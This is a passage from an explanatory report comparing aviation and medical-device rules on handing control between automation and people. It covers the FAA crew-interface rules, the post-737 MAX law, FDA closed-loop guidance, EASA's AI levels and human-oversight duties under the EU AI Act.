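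Under another provision, a malfunctioning system must not cause a dangerous deviation, assuming that the pilot begins to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". Whether a system complies therefore depends on what the manufacturer and the FAA consider reasonable. The assessment of MCAS, a different system, used a different set of assumptions, including that the pilot would respond within four seconds.

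### The crew-interface rule

The 1996 team had asked for a rule on human error that went beyond workload, and that rule took even longer. European regulators adopted one in 2007, and the FAA followed in 2013 with 14 CFR 25.1302. It covers nearly everything the crew uses from their seats, not just the autopilot.

A manufacturer has to show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks involved in its intended function. Controls and information must be clear, and usable as quickly as the task demands. Pilots must be able to see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. Equipment behaviour that matters in operation must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task.

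Trained pilots make mistakes, so the rule also requires equipment to help them manage, as far as practicable, the errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. This requirement does not cover slips in hand-flying or reckless or malicious acts.

This requirement addresses the causes of mode confusion much more directly than the transient limits do. The 777's autothrottle would have been hard to defend under it, because pulling back the levers could turn off speed control while the system stayed switched on. But predictability is harder to test than the size of a jolt. A function that a test pilot can predict after reading its logic can still baffle a captain in the first month on the type, so the result depends on which pilots the manufacturer recruits for its tests and how much they know beforehand.

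Manufacturers can also certify a new version of an old aircraft partly under older rules. Airlines often like this because pilots need less retraining, but the new version may not meet all the latest human factors requirements.

### The law after the 737 MAX

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in response to the two 737 MAX crashes. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system, such as MCAS, that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, and explain how that system can fail. They must also disclose details of autopilot and autothrottle modes, including how the aircraft displays them.

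Congress also told the FAA to improve how it evaluates pilots' responses to failures, after the NTSB criticised its methods. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, because the FAA already knew that MCAS existed.

The law's requirement for alerting systems met the most resistance. From the end of 2022, the FAA could approve a new airliner only if its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to deal with first. Two further versions of the 737 MAX did not meet this standard and were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached. Boeing argued that using the same alerting system on every 737 MAX would be safer because many pilots would move between versions. Relatives of the crash victims opposed an exemption.

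Boeing's argument had some merit, because a pilot who expects one aircraft to behave like another can make the kind of mistake the Asiana captain made. But the same argument can justify keeping any old design forever. In December 2022 Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied before the 2020 law. In return, it required two improvements across the 737 MAX fleet: an additional source of angle-of-attack information, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

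Design rules take decades to reach a whole fleet. The FAA's 2022 guidance on flightpath management reaches pilots sooner. It advises airlines to train crews to monitor the automation, to step in when the aircraft is not doing what they expect, and to keep up their hand-flying skills. This advice applies to an old 737 as much as to a new one, but it is not mandatory, and it leaves each pilot to compensate for flaws in the design.

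### The FDA's closed-loop guidance

The FDA's 2023 guidance is also non-binding, so a manufacturer can take a different approach if it satisfies the law. The guidance defines the four effects on supervisors mentioned earlier.

| Hazard | What it means | How it could spoil a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Believing the device's information without checking it | A nurse accepts the false blood pressure reading that misled the controller |
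| Complacency | Monitoring less because the device seems reliable | Nobody notices that a pump has been at its maximum rate for an hour |
| Loss of situational awareness | Knowing less about the patient or device because the device decides and acts | A doctor takes over without knowing how much drug the patient has had |
| Skill degradation | Losing the ability to decide and act because the device always does it | An anaesthetist chooses a poor dose by hand |

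The definitions are the FDA's and the examples are hypothetical.

Poor transparency is a further hazard. In the FDA's example, a patient's blood pressure starts to fall, and the device keeps it steady by giving more and more of a drug. Without the device, an alarm would sound on the patient monitor, or a nurse would notice having to raise the dose. But because the device compensates, the pressure looks normal while the patient deteriorates, which is the camouflage Bainbridge described. The FDA therefore wants the display to show how much treatment the device has been giving as well as how the patient is doing, and to warn the user when the device is close to its limits.

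The guidance explicitly mentions mode confusion. Users should be able to see which mode is active and when the device switches, and a switch between control algorithms should not disturb the treatment. When a device enters a fallback mode, it should give the user the reason and the information needed to take over, such as recent vital signs, the amount of drug delivered and how to fix the problem. Few of the aircraft in earlier sections gave their pilots comparable information.

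When a fallback relies on a person, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider how long the user will take to react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. Manufacturers should then verify that users can respond. If the instructions tell users to recognise a danger and step in, for example by monitoring the patient closely, test results should show that this is an adequate safeguard.

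Manufacturers usually run these tests in a simulated setting. The FDA warns that errors related to automation are hard to predict and may not appear there, so some devices may need testing in real use. It also wants clinical studies to record what users do when a fault occurs. Few of the anaesthesia and blood pressure trials described earlier did this in any detail. This is hard because faults may be rare, and nobody can ethically create one in a vulnerable patient to see how staff cope. Trials can measure ordinary interruptions, but simulators will remain the main place to test the worst ones.

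The FDA suggests that training should let users experience complacency and automation bias. For example, a simulated pump could work perfectly for 40 minutes and then malfunction with no obvious sign. The earlier study of pilots who trained in unpredictable scenarios gives this idea some support, though the study was small.

### IEC 60601-1-10

Much of the engineering detail is in IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop medical controllers. The FDA recommends following it or an equivalent method. Manufacturers use the standard to specify how the device should respond, for example how long it should take to settle at a new target and how far it may overshoot. They also analyse disturbances, define a fallback mode and decide which variables to log.

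The instructions for use should also give the user a mental model of the device, a description of how it works that lets the user recognise when it is reaching its limits and know what to do. An analyst could use the same description as the operator's model in a formal analysis.

The standard is strongest on the controller's behaviour, which engineers can measure on a test bench. The FDA's additional advice on human factors matters because a device might settle within two minutes and never overshoot by more than 5 per cent, yet leave its user unable to respond when the sensor falls off.

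Both documents offer less guidance on machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data rather than from written rules. The FDA states that the 2023 guidance makes no specific recommendations for it and invites manufacturers to discuss their plans individually. It does ask them to describe the model, the training data and how well those data represent the intended patients. None of this covers how a manufacturer should explain to a nurse when a learned controller is likely to give up control.

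### Learning systems in the cockpit

EASA has gone further in writing rules for systems that learn. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI, based on how the system shares work with people.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | None directly |
| 1 | Helps with information or decisions | Decides |
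| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Works with the system and oversees it |
| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Little or no intervention in real time |

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Manufacturers therefore cannot determine from the first proposal alone how to certify a learned autopilot.

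EASA argues in its paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, a point earlier regulators often missed. It wants authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions, and how the design deals with alerts, override and training. Those questions would have been useful for Air France 447 and for the proposed single-pilot cruise segments.

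In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, EASA also says it plans to limit how safety-critical early AI systems may be and not to let them keep learning in service. Developers could retrain a system on the ground and release the new version through a controlled process. The restriction on learning in service is especially sensible for handover, because a system that kept learning could change the point at which it gives control back, and pilots would have been trained on an older version.

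EASA addressed handover directly in an earlier concept paper, published in March 2024. It asks for Level 2 systems that can reassign tasks between the pilot and the system during a flight. A pilot might tell the system to handle the radio for the rest of the flight, or to carry out one check while the pilot is busy talking. The paper adds that the pilot and the system each need to know how well the other understands the situation.

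EASA wants systems that talk to detect possible misunderstandings from a pilot's replies and actions, and then to repeat, explain or ask. Autopilots have never had to detect mode confusion in their crews. This ability would be valuable, but the accidents suggest it would be hard to achieve. On the Asiana flight, the crew's actions looked ordinary for most of the time that they were wrong about the autothrottle. The concept paper also warns that human-like conversation can lead users to expect too much of a system, which would create new misunderstandings.

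EASA (2026) released the latest draft of the concept paper in June for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person in charge might be somewhere else or nobody might be supervising. If nobody is there to take over, the system needs a fallback that is safe without human help, and the requirements for alerting and informing a pilot become irrelevant.

### AI-enabled medical devices

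The FDA published separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-Enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) describes the draft's advice on human factors as fairly extensive. The advice covers use-related risk analysis, interface design and validation testing. It fills part of the gap that the 2023 guidance left, though as a draft it carries less weight.

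The FDA takes a more permissive approach to updates than EASA proposes. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes how it will modify an AI-enabled device and test each change. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan may include changes that the software makes automatically.

This lets patients benefit from improvements sooner. But a change that makes a controller more accurate may also alter when it hands back control. Suppose an update lets an insulin pump stay in automatic mode for four hours instead of two and a half without a sensor check. The average user would sleep better, but a parent who is used to a check around midnight might take its absence to mean that all is well. An update plan should therefore include tests of both users' expectations and glucose control.

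### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies many safety-related systems as "high-risk". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system, and bring it to a stop in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet, and the date has moved. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus passed the European Parliament on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. It is now in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by an international law firm, gives the new dates:

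- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which include medical devices

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A feature that organizes a pump's menus would probably be excluded, but one that calculates insulin doses would still count.

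The Act applies to aviation indirectly. EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write aviation safety rules, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as the response. Autopilot makers will therefore deal with EASA's version of Article 14 rather than with the article itself, as ventilator makers will.

### What a manufacturer has to prove about handover

| Source | Legal force | What the manufacturer has to show |
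|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1329 | Binding on new US airliner designs | The display shows modes and mode changes, and control passes without a large disturbance |
| 14 CFR 25.1302 | Binding on new US airliner designs | Trained pilots can do their tasks, predict what matters and intervene |
| FDA guidance, 2023 | Recommended | Users can take over from a fallback mode safely and in time |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Voluntary, but the FDA recommends it | The device has a defined fallback and responds as specified |
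| EASA's AI proposals | Not yet binding | The person's role is realistic, with workable alerts, override and recovery |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from August 2028 for AI in medical devices | People can understand, override and safely stop the system |

Aviation has the firmer rules, since the flight guidance rule is precise about the aircraft's motion and regulators can enforce it. The FDA asks a better question, which is whether a user can respond in the time available. It is the only source here that plainly asks for evidence of this, but it can only recommend that manufacturers provide it. None of these sources sets a standard number of seconds, which is reasonable because the time available varies so much. Regulators could still require each manufacturer to state its own figure, justify it, and report the share of tested users who met it. Comparing that figure with events in service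 would have exposed the MCAS assumption much sooner.

Article 14's requirement for a safe stop is difficult to meet in aircraft and ventilators. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all, and a ventilator's stop control must end only the automatic adjustment. A button that shut off the whole ventilator could satisfy a careless reading of the law and kill a patient.

### Objections

The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots' unions, wants tighter limits on AI than EASA proposes. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against giving AI systems even limited operational authority where safety is at stake. It considers systems unsuitable for such work if nobody can follow their reasoning.

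Taken literally, this would rule out Level 2, in which the AI makes some decisions by itself. Conventional automation already does that, for example when an Airbus autopilot flies a collision avoidance manoeuvre. The objection is much stronger against a learned system. Its designers cannot list the conditions under which it will act, so nobody can teach those conditions to pilots. The association's other demand, that AI should meet the same standards as any other safety-critical equipment, is easier to accept.

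Medical device companies face a different problem, duplicate requirements. EU device law already requires them to reduce the risk of use errors. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* describes the AI Act as a new layer on top of this law and says manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with both. According to Orrick, the amendments respond by letting the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own law has equivalent ones. They also call for unified technical standards that cover both sets of rules.

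The complaint is fair in that filing the same usability test twice would protect nobody, but this does not justify dropping the test. Whether existing device law is "equivalent" on human oversight depends on what it requires companies to show. A general duty to reduce use errors is weaker than a requirement to show that a nurse can take over from a failing controller. The lack of standards was also a major reason for the delay to 2028. Until standards exist, manufacturers will have to decide for themselves what counts as proof that a person can oversee the device.
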